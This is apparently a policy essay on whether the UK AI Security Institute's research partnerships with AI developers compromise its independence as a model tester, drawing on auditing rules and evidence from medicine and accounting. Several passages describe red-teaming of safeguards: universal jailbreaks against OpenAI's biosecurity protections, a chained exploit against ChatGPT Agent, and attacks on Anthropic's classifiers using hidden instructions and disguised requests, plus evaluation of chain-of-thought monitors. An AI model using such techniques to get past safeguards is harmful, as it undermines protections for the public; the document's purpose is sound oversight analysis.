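| Familiarity | A close or long relationship leads to a position that is not objective | Present: repeated tests bring the same people together | Much closer and more frequent contact |
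| Undue influence | Outside pressure affects the tester's judgments | Present: a company or a minister may object to a finding | Another benefit that the company can offer or withdraw |
| Management participation | Testers take on the company's own management decisions | Slight: advice on a repair may turn into designing it | Larger, if testers help to decide how the company uses a joint invention |
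| Structural | The tester's place in government hampers objective work | Present: the parent ministry has other business with the company | A little: the research may become part of a wider government deal |

Most of these threats would remain if AISI stopped doing joint research. It would still depend on companies for access, and its staff would still meet the same people each time a company released a new model. Joint research makes several of the threats worse, but self-review is the only one it largely creates.

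The bias threat can work against a company as well as for it. A tester who is convinced that a model must be dangerous may read too much into one alarming answer, and working with the company's scientists might correct her bias. Management participation can also be hard to recognise. GAO treats giving advice during an audit as routine, but objects if auditors prepare management's plan for correcting the faults the audit found. By analogy, AISI can explain how it broke a safeguard and suggest what might help, but its scientists would be doing the developer's job if they designed the repair and decided when it was good enough.

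GAO requires auditors to consider the threats both individually and together, because their effects can accumulate. The test is whether a reasonable, informed outsider would probably conclude that the auditors were independent. Such an outsider might accept a joint paper, a three-year relationship or a ministry's commercial hopes on its own, but not all three together.

### When testers judge their own invention

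AISI and Google DeepMind are already studying how to monitor a model's chain of thought, so the self-review threat could easily arise. Suppose they develop a monitor, and their joint paper reports that it caught 95 of 100 attacks. Google DeepMind then builds the monitor into the next Gemini model as a safeguard, and AISI has to judge how well it works.

If AISI's testers used the attacks in the joint paper, the monitor would do well, because its inventors designed it with those attacks in mind. AISI already avoids a similar mistake when it measures capabilities, by keeping the tasks it uses to improve its prompts separate from those in the final test. New attacks would help, but if the inventors or their close colleagues wrote them, they would probably think of the same kinds of attack as before and overlook the same kinds. This could happen even if they didn't favour Google DeepMind, because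 the inventors would already have tried to fix any weakness they knew about.

Now suppose the monitor catches only 70 of the new attacks. The testers might ask whether the attacks were unrealistic, or whether someone had set up the monitor wrongly. These are fair questions, but the testers would be less likely to ask them if it had caught 96. A low figure would also cast doubt on their own paper, so they would have a personal interest in finding a mistake in the test. Joint research could also affect results for Google DeepMind's rivals. If OpenAI used a different kind of monitor, for example, AISI's testers might mark it down for lacking features they had come to think essential.

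Under GAO's rules for auditors, which cover comparable cases, an auditor who designs an information system that will play a significant role in the operations under audit is no longer independent. In less serious cases, GAO accepts that keeping the people who did the earlier work off the audit team may be enough. But it treats all the units of an audit organisation as one body, so having a different AISI team run the test doesn't by itself remove the threat to independence. That threat can also last for years if the system stays in use.

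Much would depend on how specific AISI's help was. GAO generally sees no threat to independence when government auditors develop methods for general use. If AISI helped publish a general technique and Google DeepMind's engineers then built their own version, AISI would have only a modest stake in the product. But if AISI's scientists adjusted the monitor to suit Gemini and advised on its settings, they would have come close to designing the safeguard themselves. The partnership's labour market research is much less worrying. In performance audits, which examine how well a programme works, GAO lets auditors provide otherwise forbidden services if these are unrelated to the specific subject of the audit.

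Inventors do have one advantage as testers, since they know their invention's weaknesses. AISI's and Google DeepMind's researchers have also been frank about the general approach. Their earlier paper with other developers, which Isaac and Larter cite as an example of the collaboration, has the words "new and fragile opportunity" in its title. But calling a general approach fragile is much easier than reporting that a partner's product has failed.

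### What the parent ministry wants

GAO's structural threat concerns audit bodies inside government, such as an audit office that reports to the managers whose work it checks. AISI's position is different because Google is not part of the British government, but AISI belongs to a government that wants a lot from Google.

DSIT, then AISI's parent ministry, hoped its 2025 agreement with the company would bring new laboratories and the use of Gemini in government departments. Google had also promised to invest £5 billion in Britain, and Computer Weekly reported that it would help modernise outdated government IT. According to Kahn, the government's in-house AI team was already trying out Extract, which uses Gemini to turn old planning documents into digital data in 40 seconds instead of two hours. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, was in San Francisco the week of the announcement to promote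 a technology deal between Britain and the United States.

Suppose that AISI had found in such a week that a new Gemini model was more dangerous than expected. An official might have asked for one more round of checks before publication. Such a request is usually reasonable, but it would have delayed the finding until after the ministers had flown home, without any minister having to order a change to the report. AISI's managers might even have suggested the delay themselves, because they depend on the department for their budget. GAO counts outside interference with an audit's scope or content as undue influence, so this threat overlaps with the structural one. Nothing in the published agreements suggests that a minister has interfered with a test.

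Ministers would want Google's investment even if the AI Security Institute (AISI) did no research with the company, but the research partnership makes this conflict of interest somewhat worse. AISI calls the partnership "an important part" of DSIT's wider deal, so a public dispute about a test could now embarrass the ministers who announced that deal. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office has created a more direct conflict. If AISI tested an AI system that the Cabinet Office was introducing across the civil service, it would be judging its own department's project.

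Ministers also have good reasons to want accurate results. They need to know about threats to national security, and the public would blame them if they bought a dangerous system for the civil service. But a government can announce an investment straight away, while the harm that testers warn of may come years later or not at all. The law protects some audit bodies from this pressure, for example by giving them a head who answers to the legislature and whom ministers can't dismiss. AISI is part of a government department and has no such protection.

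### What pulls the other way

AISI's staff are scientists and civil servants, and both professions have rules against slanting results. Under AISI's elicitation protocol, researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and report both negative and positive results to their colleagues. They also use consistent formats, so others might be able to tell if a tester made fewer attempts on a partner's model. But testers have the most discretion in the more intuitive and creative parts of elicitation, which AISI treats as "evolving norms".

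The Civil Service Code forbids British officials to ignore inconvenient facts or to accept benefits that might reasonably seem to compromise their judgment. GAO is stricter with its own analysts and auditors, who must attest to their independence every two weeks, according to its *Updating Government Auditing Standards*. Such rules work best against interests that people know they have. Accountants also had a code of ethics, and the chairman of one of their committees told the SEC in 2000, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." Moore and colleagues thought this was a noble sentiment but not strong evidence of objectivity.

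Reputation is probably a stronger protection, because AISI's influence depends on people believing its results. But accounting firms also had reputations to protect and faced lawsuits, and Moore and colleagues doubted that these distant risks could outweigh the immediate rewards of pleasing a client. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had an internal group to uphold its standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's advice on Enron.

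AISI's mistakes might be discovered sooner than an auditor's. Once a model is public, thousands of people try to get past its safeguards, and if AISI had called those safeguards strong, it could be embarrassed within days. But a mistake about the most dangerous capabilities could stay hidden for a long time, because few outsiders can safely or legally check whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

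Moore and colleagues also argue that people examine their own reasoning more critically when they must justify it to experts whose respect they need and whose views they can't easily guess. Scientists outside AISI could be that audience. Joint research gives testers a reason to also want the respect of the developer's scientists, and testers can easily guess which result those scientists hope for.

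## What does the tester gain from the company, and what could the company take away?

AISI can test any public model as an ordinary user would. To find weaknesses that ordinary users miss, its testers need material only the developer has, and the developer decides whether to share it. The best public evidence of what this sharing can achieve comes from 2025, when AISI and CAISI spent months testing safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic.

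### What close work achieved in 2025

In May 2025 AISI began attacking the safeguards meant to stop people using OpenAI's products for biological harm. It had advantages that real attackers lack. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company gave the testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, "helpful only" models and its internal guidance on what counts as misuse. AISI could also read the chains of thought of the models that monitor for dangerous conversations. OpenAI switched off some protections so that AISI could examine others separately, and it disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

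The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat a safeguard across many different forbidden requests. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain its filters. An article from CEPA, an American think tank, later claimed that OpenAI had fixed all the weaknesses before GPT-5's release, but OpenAI did not claim that itself.

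CAISI worked on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. Its testers found two flaws, which they first thought an attacker couldn't use because of other protections. After more analysis they found a way around those protections, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

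Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the company's Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the classifiers, models with varying amounts of protection, documents about the design and its known weaknesses, and the scores the classifiers gave each attempt. The teams were in touch every day during the busiest periods.

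The testers got past the classifiers with hidden instructions, disguised requests and attacks that a program had improved by trial and error. Anthropic patched the weakness to hidden instructions and improved its detection of disguised requests. It redesigned the whole safeguard after one universal jailbreak, because a simple patch would not have stopped similar attacks. When it published its account, the company was still using the results of the automated attacks to improve its defences.

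The companies wrote these descriptions of their own products, and both had an interest in presenting the work as a success. Neither published a full list of the weaknesses with the date each was fixed. The AI Security Institute mostly referred readers to the companies' posts, though it confirmed that it had needed the non-public tools and safeguard details. Still, the basic account is credible, because a company gains little by inventing a dozen weaknesses in its own safeguards.

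Governments gained as well. In April 2026, UK ministers used AISI's tests of Mythos, a new Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, in their *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), sent about a week after Anthropic announced the model. Without AISI's access to the model, the government would have had to rely on Anthropic's word or wait for others to test it.

### Which gains needed joint research?

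Most of these gains required deep access but not joint research. AISI found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitors because its testers could read the monitors' reasoning and switch protections on and off. OpenAI could have given the same access to testers who were not planning to write a paper with its scientists.

Both companies argue that a long collaboration achieves more than a single test because testers come to know the system well. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent supports this, since a team with only a week might have accepted its first conclusion that the flaws were harmless. That is a reason to test the same product for months, but it doesn't show that testers and developers should also share research projects. Neither company wrote that it gave testers access in return for joint research.

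But long testing can also bring familiarity and self-review threats. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger during the work. That is probably true, but AISI was partly judging the results of its own advice.

A few gains do seem to need joint work. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier it developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. Neither could easily have built the classifier alone, because Anthropic has the model and the conversations, while the agency knows which nuclear information is dangerous and can't share all of it with a company. But the self-review threat would arise if the agency later had to test the classifier.

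AISI's research with Google DeepMind on chains of thought could also give its testers methods to use on every company's models.

Joint research may also help the tester recruit and keep staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with attracting excellent scientists even though it pays less than private companies. Interesting research is presumably one reason they come, and some might leave if the institute only ran tests. A company may also share its secrets more readily with scientists it already knows. Better access is probably the best argument for combining testing with joint research, but nobody has published a comparison of the access AISI gets from its research partners and from other developers.

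The arrangement works well as long as testers and developers want the same thing. The AI Security Institute says its safeguard work is meant to help governments understand the risks and to help developers improve their security. CAISI's role is closer to a helper's. According to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), President Trump tasked it with collaborating with American developers to protect the private sector, and it had "assisted" them for a year. If a company can repair a flaw in a day, the work serves both aims. The aims conflict when a company can't repair the flaw before release, or doesn't want the public to hear about it. The company's power to withdraw access matters most in those cases.

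### The access dispute of autumn 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, for approved partners only. Eight days later Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that the company had declined to submit the model to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. British officials told the Financial Times that the decision pointed to a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

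AISI could still test the model later if Anthropic allowed it. But as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out, AISI had missed the period before launch when a developer can change the safeguards. The 2025 collaborations had been most useful during that period.

Later in September AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote about this to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. Byrne had already complained on 7 September that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request to meet (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. He attributed AISI's ability to test important new models to its "trusted relationships", according to Mint's *White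 House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official told Politico that the White House made the request because the companies were American and the government wanted to make American systems secure before its partners saw the models.

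The official also claimed that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, American testers must have finished with Astra before AISI received it. The request had precedents. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an executive order had already provided for a voluntary preview in which the US government would see some models before any other trusted partner. In June the administration had gone further and ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. The administration later lifted that order.

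AISI got its access back in October. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, and NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* presented this as a reversal by Washington. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the gap at 17 days, counting from Politico's report to the first news of the change. It's hard to say how much AISI missed in that time. Ministers never confirmed that it had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express, and Narayan didn't list all the models it was now testing.

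To keep the access, Britain had to negotiate with both the companies and the US government. Narayan said in a speech quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* that the talks took place at the United Nations and at a gathering King Charles held in Scotland. Narayan admitted that a country relying on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI therefore has two relationships to protect. Even if an American company doesn't mind an embarrassing report, ministers may worry about how the US government will react to it.

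### Was anyone punishing AISI?

Nothing in the reporting of this dispute suggests that anyone was punishing AISI for a bad test result. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States, which would be a poor way to punish AISI alone, and the White House made the same request to both companies. However, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation for withholding the model, so its motives are not entirely clear.

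AISI's history with Mythos also counts slightly against the idea that a harsh report would end a tester's access. In April it reported that the first version was much better at hacking than earlier models. That evidently didn't end its access, because by June it had seen both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to a minister's statement to the House of Lords reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). However, Anthropic had already decided that Mythos was too dangerous to release, so AISI was confirming what the company believed. A report that Anthropic's safeguards had failed in the week it was advertising them would be a better test of its tolerance.

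A company could also retaliate without anyone outside noticing. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the government keeps answering this way, the public would probably not learn if a company stopped sending models after a bad report. A company could instead send a model a week late, or leave out the "helpful only" version, and have a plausible excuse.

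A company can influence testers without retaliating, because they may hold back if they think the company could retaliate. The events of 2026 made losing access much easier to imagine. They also showed that a research partnership doesn't guarantee access, since Anthropic had a research collaboration with AISI and still withheld its model.

### Would a partnership make the tester bolder or more timid?

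Suppose AISI finds a serious weakness in a model. It can tell only the developer, or it can also publish the finding. Say publication is worth 1 unit more than private feedback, and future access to the developer's models is worth 8. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

If publishing creates a chance *p* of losing access, the expected loss is 8 × *p*. Publishing is worthwhile only if this loss is less than 1, so *p* must be below 12.5%.

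If AISI also has joint research worth 4 units, which it would lose along with the access, it risks 12 units in total, and the limit on *p* falls to 1/12, or about 8.3%. On this reasoning, a partnership makes the tester more timid by giving it more to lose.

But a partnership might also make the company less likely to end AISI's access. The company would lose the joint research too, and its scientists might persuade their managers that the testers had been fair. Suppose the partnership cuts the chance of losing access from 15% to 6%. Without the partnership, AISI's expected loss from publishing is 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 units, so it doesn't publish. With the partnership, the expected loss is 12 × 0.06 = 0.72 units, so AISI publishes.

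The result changes again if the partnership makes no difference to the company's reaction. The table compares the two cases.

| Case | Chance of losing access | Units at risk | Expected cost of publishing | Does AISI publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership calms the company: without it | 15% | 8 | 1.2 | No |
| Partnership calms the company: with it | 6% | 12 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Partnership has no effect on the company: without it | 10% | 8 | 0.8 | Yes |
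| Partnership has no effect on the company: with it | 10% | 12 | 1.2 | No |

Theory alone therefore can't show whether joint research makes a tester more or less willing to publish bad news. In this example, the partnership encourages publication only if it reduces the chance of losing access by enough to outweigh the extra 4 units at risk. That depends on how companies behave, and the 2026 dispute provides little evidence about this because AISI didn't lose access over a bad report.

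In the example, the dispute could weaken a company's hold over AISI. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the White House will cut off access whatever AISI publishes. Then AISI can expect to keep, on average, only 6 of the 8 units even if it stays silent. Without a partnership, the limit on *p* rises from 12.5% to about 16.7%, so AISI has less reason to hold back.

The example leaves out a lot. AISI's leaders don't know these probabilities, and they might care so much about warning the public that they would publish at almost any risk. A company can also reduce access without ending it. Above all, the example covers only a deliberate choice about whether to publish an honest result. Unconscious bias could stop the testers from finding the weakness at all.

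### What if the tester could insist?

The European Union has tried to remove this kind of dependence by law. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents the company supplies don't show whether it is obeying the act. The office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate risks to the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists.

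The Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must give its reasons and set a deadline. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In the example above, a tester that could compel access would keep the 8 units of access whatever it published. If it also had a research partnership, it would risk only the 4 units of joint research, and publishing would be worthwhile if the chance of losing them was below 25%. The power to compel access would make the tester much more willing to publish, but a partnership would still give the company some influence.

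Compelled access might also be worth less than 8 units. A company can obey an order to provide a model without building special test versions, explaining its design or answering questions every day, and AISI and CAISI relied on this kind of help in 2025. Article 92 doesn't let the AI Office routinely test every model before release. The act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so it probably wouldn't cover a model like Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic offered it only to American organisations.

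It is unclear whether the Commission has used Article 92 yet. Its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began only in August 2026. The following month, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, started testing Mythos 5 after months of talks to get the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ENISA doesn't have the AI Office's powers under Article 92, so its case is weak evidence of how well compulsion would work. But ENISA too had to negotiate for access, and it still didn't have Mythos 5.1.

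Britain still relies on persuasion. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A few days later Anthropic declined to give MPs the full text of a report on the company by METR, a non-profit evaluator. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied that he understood the company's fear of helping its competitors, and asked for a confidential copy instead.

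Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should depend less on early access by doing more work that doesn't need it, such as supporting British testing firms or studying how to verify what AI agents have done. AISI would then have less to lose by publishing bad news about a company. But it would still need early access to find a dangerous weakness before the public gets the model.

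## Do ties to a company change what evaluators find in other fields?

Governments have been testing advanced AI models for only about three years, and they publish few of the results. Medicine and accounting have a much longer record, and researchers in both fields have compared thousands of judgments by people with and without ties to the company concerned.

### Drug trials that companies pay for

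The largest body of evidence concerns medical studies that the maker of a drug or device runs or pays for. In 2017 Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues. It pooled papers that each compared company-run or company-funded studies with independently funded ones. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the review included 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials.

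Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, 1.17 to 1.37). They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported favourable results and 50 drew favourable conclusions, the figures for sponsored studies would be about 64 and 67.

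Lundh and his colleagues found that sponsored and independent studies did about equally well at assigning patients to treatments at random, keeping track of them and reporting all the planned outcomes. Sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the standard checks for bias could not explain the difference in results between sponsored and independent studies.

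A trial can pass all these checks and still be designed around a question that suits the sponsor. When an earlier edition of the review came out, Lundh told ScienceNordic that companies sometimes test a new drug against an old one that doctors no longer use as the standard treatment, or against too low a dose of a rival. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of company-funded trials, most of which compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Even a faultless trial of this kind can't show a doctor whether a competitor's drug is better.

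Sponsors can also influence how researchers describe their results. In six papers that checked this, sponsored studies reached conclusions that matched their own results 83% as often as independent studies did.

A more innocent explanation for some of the difference is that companies presumably prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work, and they are sometimes right. The review's claim that sponsorship "leads to" favourable findings seems a little too strong, because nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

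The effect also varies between fields. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 earlier studies of surgical research, of which five found a link with sponsorship and six didn't. In nutrition the link looks much stronger. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's makers had paid for the study. None of the 16 experiments funded only by industry had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 others.

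AISI mostly tests AI for dangers, and the review has little evidence on whether sponsored studies play down a product's harms. Only four papers had usable figures on this. Their combined estimate was 1.37, with a range from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsorship might make reports of harm much more favourable to the product, somewhat less favourable, or no different.

### Votes on new medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine can go on sale. For some drugs, it first asks a committee of outside experts to vote, though it doesn't have to follow their advice. Like AISI's testers, these experts judge a product on behalf of a government, so they are a closer comparison than a company's own researchers.

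Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She separated members whose only financial ties were to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, from members who also had ties to its competitors. The table compares both groups with members who had no ties. An odds ratio above 1 means the group was more likely to vote in the sponsor's favour. Her published p-values imply the approximate ranges in the last column.

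| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 1.04 to 2.14 |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.77 to 1.75 |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 1.6 to 15 |

The Incidental Economist's *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) gives the same results as probabilities. Committee members overall had a 52% chance of voting for the sponsor. The chance was 63% for members with ties only to the sponsor and 84% for those who sat on advisory boards only for the sponsor. The table gives such a wide range for the 84% figure that the true effect could be much smaller.

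The kind of tie mattered. Members who owned part of the sponsor or gave paid talks for it also tended to vote more favourably, according to Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), a press release from the study's publisher. The nearest equivalents to AISI's ties with Google DeepMind are grants to a member's employer and work as a researcher on a company's grant, and the release doesn't list either among the ties that tilted votes. But they made up only 13% and 9% of the reported conflicts, so the study may have had too few cases to detect an effect.

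Other studies of the same committees have found little or no effect. Golec and Cooper's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2015), a report for a law and economics centre at George Mason University, counted only votes on whether to recommend a drug. It found almost no sign that conflicts of interest affected the outcome of these 5,719 votes. When the FDA went on to approve a drug, members with conflicts were about 40% less likely than the others to have disagreed with it. Golec and Cooper also pointed out that Pham-Kanter had included votes on every kind of question. Some meetings had 17 votes and others only one, so a few meetings with many votes could have produced her main result.

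This is a reasonable criticism, but their own comparison puts all members with conflicts together. Where the records showed the type of conflict, 89% of conflicts involved a competitor and only 25% the sponsor, so a bias towards sponsors could easily disappear in that group. AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened* reports that the FDA usually follows its committees, so its final decision is also a doubtful measure of who voted correctly. The George Mason centre accepts corporate donations, which doesn't make the analysis wrong but is the kind of tie the report was studying.

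In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies and called the evidence on whether financial ties are linked to committee members' votes mixed. They found a much stronger pattern among members of the public who speak at the meetings, where speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of praising the product. Some of this probably reflects who chooses to come, since companies have reason to encourage their supporters to speak. The FDA also screens committee members for conflicts, so the experts with the most serious conflicts may never vote.

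Even where ties affect votes, they may not change decisions. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, an earlier study of the FDA committees found only a weak link between ties and votes, and removing everyone with a conflict would not have changed the outcome of any meeting in the study. This is less reassuring for AISI than for the FDA. Most FDA committees have 11 to 13 members, so the others can outvote one biased expert. An AI evaluation usually ends in one report, and if the person who led the elicitation stopped too early, her colleagues may have no other results to compare with hers.

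### One partner or many

Pham-Kanter was surprised that members with ties to several companies voted much like members with none. In an interview with Relias Media, she suggested that these members may have depended less on any one company, or that they may have differed from other members to begin with, perhaps by being more expert or more sceptical. If the first explanation is right, AISI could reduce bias by offering every developer a similar partnership. If the second is right, extra partnerships would not help, because having several ties did not reduce the members' bias.

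The difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The likely range for members with several ties runs from about 0.77 to 1.75, which includes the 1.49 that Pham-Kanter found for members tied only to the sponsor. Her result is compatible with members with several ties having no bias, or having as much as those tied only to the sponsor.

Still, competing ties plausibly cancel out in part. An expert with money in both a drug's maker and its main rival gains something whichever way the vote goes. AISI is in a somewhat similar position because it does joint research with Anthropic and Microsoft as well as Google DeepMind. If its testers went easy on Gemini, they would be unfair to other partners whose goodwill they also want. Google DeepMind would have more influence if it were AISI's only partner.

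But this protection works best for comparisons between partners, and it does nothing for a developer that has no partnership. AISI could treat all its partners equally and still be harder on xAI, with which it has no publicly known research agreement.

Having many partners also doesn't help when they all want the same answer. Suppose AISI found that monitoring chains of thought was too unreliable to use as a safeguard in any product. Every partner that relied on it would be unhappy, and no rival would welcome the finding. AISI could find it harder to publish such a result with many partners than with one.

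AISI also can't turn to one company for access to another's unreleased models. If Google DeepMind stopped cooperating, AISI could move its joint research to Anthropic, but Anthropic couldn't give it an unreleased version of Gemini.

Pham-Kanter's evidence is also about individuals. AISI may have several partners while one of its scientists spends three years working only with Google DeepMind. If that scientist then tests Gemini, her position is closer to that of the committee members with a single tie.

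### Accountants who also sell other services

The studies of accountants are more directly relevant to the self-review threat. Accounting firms used to design financial information systems for companies and then audit the figures those systems produced. The United States banned this and several other services in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal.

Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, tested whether evidence supported the ban. They compared the fees paid to auditors between 1995 and 2000 by companies that had restated their accounts, meaning they had to correct published figures, and by similar companies that had not. If extra services made auditors lenient, the companies with restatements should have bought more of them.

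Kinney and colleagues found no statistically significant link between restatements and what companies paid their auditors for two of the services that Congress was most worried about, designing information systems and helping with internal audits. They found some link for a mixed category of services that the companies had not specified. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax services had significantly fewer restatements. Larger companies accounted for most of these patterns.

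The tax result suggests that auditors can learn more about a company by doing other work for it. Someone who prepares a company's tax return may notice mistakes that an ordinary audit would miss. Joint research could give AISI's scientists the same advantage with Gemini. But well-run companies may be more likely to buy tax advice from their auditors, and the study can't rule out that explanation.

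Restatements are also an imperfect measure of bad auditing, because they only include errors that somebody found and corrected. If a lenient auditor helped keep an error hidden, the company's accounts would look sound. AI testing has a similar problem, since a model with a weakness that AISI missed and nobody else discovered would look just like a safe one.

Later research has not settled the matter. According to a paper in Accounting Horizons, reported by CPA Practice Advisor (2020), the many studies of auditors' tax services have had mixed results, and regulators had created an atmosphere in which companies bought fewer of these services from their auditors to look more independent. If Kinney and colleagues are right about the benefits, some of those companies may have ended up with worse audits. AISI could make the same mistake if it gave up useful research just to look independent.

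### How much applies to a government tester?

The sizes of these effects can't be applied directly to AISI. A company that sponsors a drug trial often chooses the question and may employ the people who answer it. Google DeepMind doesn't control AISI's tests in this way, so the Cochrane review is a better guide to the safety tests that developers run on their own models than to AISI's. The strongest ties in Pham-Kanter's study were those with the most personal gain, such as shares in the company, and AISI's scientists are paid nothing through the partnership with Google DeepMind.

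FDA rules cover one kind of tie that resembles AISI's. An expert counts as having a conflict if a drug company funds her university, even if she gets none of the money and the grant is unrelated to her work. *Association of Appearance of Conflicts of Interest With Voting Behavior* (Xu, Emenanjo and colleagues, 2017) examined a looser category of conflicts among members of the FDA's committees. Most of these conflicts belonged to someone other than the member, such as her employer. The paper found no link between them and how members voted. Its samples were small, but this is some evidence that an employer's ties affect people less than their own do. An AISI scientist with no part in the joint research would be in roughly this position, but one who hoped to be an author of the joint paper would have a more personal interest.

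There is much less evidence on interests of that second kind, and The Incidental Economist points out that researchers have studied professional and ideological conflicts less than financial ones. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a report on the FDA's committees, treated "intellectual bias" as a separate problem from money. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* describes how researchers who have staked their careers on a theory may resist evidence against it. This is plausible and would apply to the inventors of a safeguard. Neither source measures how much it changes people's judgments, but the lack of good estimates doesn't mean the effect is small.

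One older study suggests that contact with a company can matter even when people don't think it does. It followed doctors who went to two all-expenses-paid symposia on new drugs. According to The Incidental Economist, 85% of the doctors interviewed said the trips wouldn't influence their use of the drugs, but their prescriptions for those drugs nearly tripled, a much larger increase than the national one. The doctors got a free trip and also spent days hearing about the products, and the study doesn't show which of these changed their behaviour. AISI's scientists don't get a free trip, but they do get a lot of information from the company and spend time with its staff.

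Two findings from medicine seem to apply to AI better than the rest. The first is that ordinary quality checks can miss bias. Testers could follow their protocol, record every attempt and score the answers correctly, and still make a model look safer than it is by choosing a favorable comparison group. They could do this without being paid, because they found the developer's arguments for that comparison convincing.

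The second is that companies can influence which questions researchers ask. The article that described the choice of drug comparisons also cites a study of research projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40% of them dealt with lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, and only 10% with highly processed food. The researchers might still have reported all their results honestly. AISI pays for its own work and can choose its own topics, but it agrees the subjects of joint research with the company, and its scientists have limited time. If they spend it on risks that a developer is happy to discuss, other risks will get less attention, however objective each test is.

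## Have government testers gone easier on their partners?

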